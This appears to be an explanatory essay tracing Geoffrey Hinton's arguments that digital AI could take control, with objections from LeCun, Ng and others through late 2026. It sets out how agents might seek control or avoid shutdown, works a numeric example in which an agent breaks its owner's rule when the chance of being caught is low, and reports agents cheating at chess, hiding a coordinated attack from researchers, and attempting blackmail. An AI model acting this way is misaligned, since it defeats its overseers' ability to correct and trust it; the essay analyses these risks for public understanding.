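For Hinton, mortality is a drawback that comes with cheap, low-power hardware. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, adopt his term but treat mortality as a basis for building intelligent systems. In their account, living things perceive, learn and act to survive in surroundings that could destroy them. They argue that machines may need the same drive to reach general intelligence, and that engineers should therefore design software and hardware as one system that has to maintain itself.

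Ororbia and Friston also argue that a machine could save a lot of energy by computing where it stores its weights, since moving data between a processor and a separate memory chip uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. This is a better reason to put memory and computation together than to make machines mortal, because digital circuits can also compute inside or close to their memory. The claim about survival is harder to assess because the paper offers a theoretical framework and not an experiment. Language models already write and reason without having to keep themselves alive, but a drive to survive could still matter for the full range of animal behaviour, which Ororbia and Friston want machines to match.

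### The forecast and the results of 2026

Huszár reported that Hinton expected smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In some fields, AI was already doing expert work before that period began. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The news site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3.

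AI did much worse at inventing a way to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

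The successes support Hinton's conclusion more than his explanation. Weight sharing makes it practical to train models of this size, but a proof or a correct calculation does not show that backpropagation learns better than a brain. A network with a worse learning method could overtake experts if its copies trained on thousands of times as much material, or if it reasoned about a problem for longer. Comparing the learning methods would require giving people and networks the same experience and measuring what each learned.

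Epoch AI's task comes a little closer to such a test, because the models had to learn from a limited number of costly experiments. Huszár's first objection matters most here, since extra copies help less when there is little new evidence to share. The poor results are consistent with his objection, but the models may also have failed because they chose or interpreted experiments badly.

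## Why did he fear that machines would take control, and how did others respond?

A machine that knows more than people do will not necessarily try to rule them. To argue that superior intelligence could lead to a takeover, Hinton added claims about goals, power and deception that drew little on his own research. In the Cambridge lecture, he credited Roger Grosse, a colleague in Toronto, with convincing him that the danger was serious.

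### From sub-goals to control

Hinton was partly afraid of how people would use AI. In Beijing he said that bad actors would want superintelligent systems to influence elections and win wars, and that some were already using AI in these ways. Even a machine with no aims of its own could do enormous harm if it followed a tyrant's orders.

Losing control is a different danger, which arises from how AI agents pursue goals. An agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve a goal, has to break that goal into sub-goals, and it is more useful if people don't have to spell these out. At the same conference, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of travelling from New York to Beijing. He must first get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires getting up from his chair. As Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*,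 Hinton thought an agent would quickly notice that getting more control is a useful sub-goal for almost any goal. Control could mean money, computing power or other people's passwords. Staying switched on is another such sub-goal, since an agent achieves nothing after someone shuts it down. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on one of his later interviews, stresses that nobody would have to build in a survival instinct, because the agent could work out by reasoning that it needs to stay on.

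Whether an agent acts on such a sub-goal depends on how much it can expect to lose. Suppose an agent gains 100 points for finishing a task and has a 90% chance of success. Using an account that its owner has forbidden would raise that chance to 95%, which is worth 5 points on average. If the agent has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose 100 points, breaking the rule loses it 10 points on average, so it does better to obey. A more skilful agent with only a 2% chance of being caught would lose 2 points on average, so it does better to break the rule.

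Hinton worried most about machines' skill at deception. He expected superintelligent systems to become extremely good at deceiving people, and then to act through them. Alluding to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, he said that someone could invade a building in Washington without going there, by persuading others that invading it would save democracy.

Finally, Hinton said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controls a much more intelligent one. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because the known cases of such a gap in intelligence all involve evolved creatures, and the less intelligent one never designed the other.

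Hinton himself saw "one fairly small advantage" in the fact that people built these machines. The machines may therefore lack the competitive, aggressive goals that evolution gave to humans and their ancestors, and perhaps people can also give them ethical principles. In Cambridge he urged companies to put about as much effort into making AI safe as into developing it. He had no solution, and told the Beijing audience he hoped young researchers would find one.

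Most of this argument does not follow from the comparison of brains with digital computers. An analog machine that could never share its weights would also gain from more control, as an ambitious politician does, and misuse depends on who owns a machine. The comparison does support the claim that machines may soon become much more intelligent than people. It also suggests that a hostile system would be hard to destroy, since copies could survive on other computers. Hinton's abstract for the Cambridge lecture predicts only greater intelligence. By November 2023, his abstract for a talk at MIT added that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence "if" it ever wanted to take control, but nothing he wrote there about hardware or learning shows that it would want to.

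### LeCun's and Ng's objections

LeCun spoke in Beijing by video on 9 June, the day before Hinton. According to the rough transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), he thought the AI of the time was nowhere near human intelligence. Language models could not really reason or plan, he said, partly because they perform a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. They had learned from text alone and knew nothing of the physical world, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Their mistakes would also pile up. If each word has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct is

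(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

When *e* is 0.1%, the chance is 37% for a 1,000-word answer and less than 1% for a 5,000-word answer. LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using such models.

LeCun wanted to replace large language models with systems that predict the results of possible actions, assign each result a cost and choose the actions with the lowest total. Some costs would measure progress on the task. Others, which the system could not change, would penalise harm. Such a machine would have sub-goals, but any plan to seize power would have too high a cost for it to choose. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University raised the concern that a safety cost might not work as specified. LeCun answered that getting the costs right would take careful engineering, but that one mistake would not let AI escape and take over the world. He compared asking whether superintelligence can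 be safe to asking an engineer in 1930 whether turbojets could be safe, when nobody had yet invented them, and said they later became extremely reliable.

A few days later LeCun told journalists that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, the BBC reported. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but Hinton had already granted in Beijing that machines might lack that desire. He feared they would take control as a means to something else. At the Collision conference in Toronto later that month he again said that AI models "may well develop the goal of taking control", according to University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. He has also complained on X that LeCun can call the risk tiny only by giving almost no weight to the opinions of equally qualified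 experts. Their disagreement is a reason for LeCun to be less certain, though it doesn't show that Hinton is right.

Hinton and LeCun disagree most deeply about whether people will be able to learn from failures. Engineers made turbojets reliable over decades, partly by studying engines that had failed. LeCun's analogy to turbojets works if the early failures of powerful AI are small enough to study and repair. Hinton thinks a takeover would allow no such correction, and said "you don't get a second chance" in an interview described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

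Several of LeCun's claims about capability are out of date. Language models now solve physics problems that would take an expert a day, which requires long chains of reasoning. They can write out more steps for a harder problem, so the amount of computation is not fixed. They can also notice and correct earlier mistakes, which LeCun's formula doesn't account for, and many of them learn from images as well as text. His five-year forecast runs until June 2028, but the leading systems of December 2026 are still built on large language models. His point about the teenage driver has held up better, since models are still poor at learning from a small amount of new experience. These developments don't test his claim about safe objectives, because it concerned a kind of system that he said nobody had yet built.

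Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected on different grounds. In mid-2023 he wrote that he could not see how AI would cause human extinction, and that it would help people deal with real threats to survival such as pandemics and climate change. He and Hinton talked that June and agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a common view of the risks, as climate scientists have. By October they were arguing in public. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction because strict regulation would hurt their smaller competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google in order to speak freely about the threat. That answers the charge as it applies to him but not to the companies, though the danger could still be real even if Ng is right about their motives.

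### Agents that broke the rules

By 2025 researchers had some evidence of the behaviour Hinton predicted, mostly from artificial tests. Fortune China (2025) mentions a study in which AI models cheated at chess, for example by altering the game's files. In July 2026 the behaviour affected a real target when hundreds of OpenAI's agents made a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton notes that people had told the agents to exploit a software flaw, but that the agents worked out for themselves how to collaborate and hide their actions from human researchers.

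In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to that attack. Ma also mentions cases in which an AI system tried to blackmail a researcher it saw as a threat to its task.

Blackmail, like the deception Hinton had warned about in Beijing, is a way for a system to get people to act for it. But these systems were carrying out tasks people had given them, and the incidents do not show that any of them had lasting power as a goal.

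LeCun's turbojet analogy depends on people being able to study failures and fix them. People could still study these failures and respond to them, but OpenAI's extra safeguards did not prevent further hacks.

### The reception in Britain and China

Huszár, the machine-learning researcher who questioned Hinton's account of learning, wrote that some colleagues in Cambridge were considering changing research direction after hearing Hinton's warnings. He wrote this in the week after the lecture, so it does not show how many of them later did so.

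On 30 May 2023, five days after the lecture, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and hundreds of others signed it, but LeCun did not. There is no evidence that the lecture led to the statement, and Hinton had been giving interviews about the danger since the start of May. At the Beijing conference, the physicist Max Tegmark told the audience that many prominent Chinese researchers had also signed the statement.

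Some people in China had voiced similar worries before Hinton spoke there. On 26 May Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, warned in a speech in Beijing against losing control of advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. The conference where Hinton spoke, two weeks later, gave them a prominent platform. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at its opening, as China Policy reported, and *China's Underestimated AI Convening Power* notes that the ministry and the city government backed the academy that organised it. A Chinese researcher in the audience told Global Times that the gathering reaffirmed his belief that "science knows no boundaries". However, Concordia AI doubted that any government, in China or elsewhere, would necessarily act quickly on extreme risks.

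Hinton continued to meet Chinese scientists. In 2024 he took part in a two-day dialogue in Beijing with Bengio, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the academy's founding and current chairmen. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the participants agreed on red lines that AI development should not cross, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. Jin and Qian (2025) report in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that Hinton joined a further dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 and signed its consensus statement with more than 20 other experts.

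He also gave a public talk in Shanghai, where he compared AI to a tiger cub. The owner of a cub must either train it never to attack or get rid of it, and Hinton thought people could not get rid of AI. He thought they could not rely on switching it off either, because it would talk its operators out of doing so as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. But he told Jin and Qian that countries could cooperate on this problem. They would compete over many uses of AI, he said, but none wanted AI to take over, so a country that found a way to prevent this would gladly tell the others. Tegmark had argued much the same in Beijing two years earlier, when he called the race to build uncontrollable AI a "suicide race". The argument is strongest for research that only makes AI less inclined to seize control. A country might be slower to share a method that also made its AI more useful to its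 army.

Not all Chinese commentators agreed with Hinton. According to Huanqiu, Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, told a reporter after the Shanghai talk that digital intelligence is fast and easy to copy but lacks consciousness and a mature way of evolving by itself. He said that brains adapt to complex situations after only a few examples. His view of consciousness differs from that of Hinton, who thinks that chatbots may already have subjective experience.

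### A new title and a new remedy

The Shanghai talk was called "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", the title Hinton had used for most later versions of the lecture. In Toronto in October 2023, he said his best guess was that machines would take over and that humanity was "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, though he hoped he was wrong. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, wondered whether the best AI systems might side with people because they found them interesting. She pointed out to him that someone can be worth talking to without being the more intelligent party, if they know something the other doesn't. The university also noted that Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had just published a paper asking companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At Oxford in February 2024, Hinton repeated that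 people could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted control, and said he had once thought such systems might be up to a century away, according to University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture*.

In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades. This estimate is compatible with his guess in Toronto, because machines could take control without killing everyone.

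In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers stop trying to keep AI submissive and instead give it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. In Beijing he had no example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but he now pointed to a baby controlling its mother, Fortune China reported. He also thought most such AI mothers would refuse to give up the instinct because they would not want people to die. A few months later he admitted that the idea was still fairly new to him, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

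The proposal addresses the weakness of threats and monitoring. An agent that only fears being caught will break a rule once it can hide well enough, but one that cares about people has a reason not to hurt them even when nobody is watching. However, evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, and machines did not evolve. Hinton had counted this as an advantage in Beijing, but it means that developers would have to create the care themselves, and he did not know how. A baby's control is also very limited. It can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where the family lives. People under caring machines might similarly be safe and still have lost control of their future.

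Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also spoke at Ai4, rejected the maternal framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, CNN reported. LeCun was more favourable, describing the idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build objectives and guardrails into the machine, including submission to humans and empathy. By then the two old opponents agreed that safety would have to come from a machine's objectives, but they still disagreed about how hard this would be to arrange. When Hinton repeated the proposal in New York in 2026, cognitive scientists argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

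### Hinton's warnings in late 2026

In September 2026 Hinton explained in an interview with *The Atlantic* why intelligence alone would not make a machine safe. If someone asked an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said, a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But a machine can understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton thought that current systems cared mainly about achieving whatever goal they had. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, Ma reported.

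Hinton's language became more urgent in October, when he told the *Guardian* that "now we're creating alien beings" and that people had only a couple of years to adapt. The day the interview appeared, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures.

Hinton was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10% to 20% estimate was "not grounded on science". Huang was partly right. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and five years later hospitals still needed them. But Hinton's more recent expectation of rapid progress has held up well. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he was pointing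 to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin reported. The bus comparison works even if 10% is only a rough guess, because most people would also refuse at 1%. It helps less in deciding how much progress to give up for safety, because that decision depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and Hinton has no method for telling them apart.

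By November, Hinton also wanted everyone developing AI to slow down. In an interview for Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he said there was a significant chance that AI would exterminate humanity, and that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with it. He was glad that Anthropic warned about the dangers of its own technology, but he was not persuaded by its argument for pressing ahead in case China got there first.
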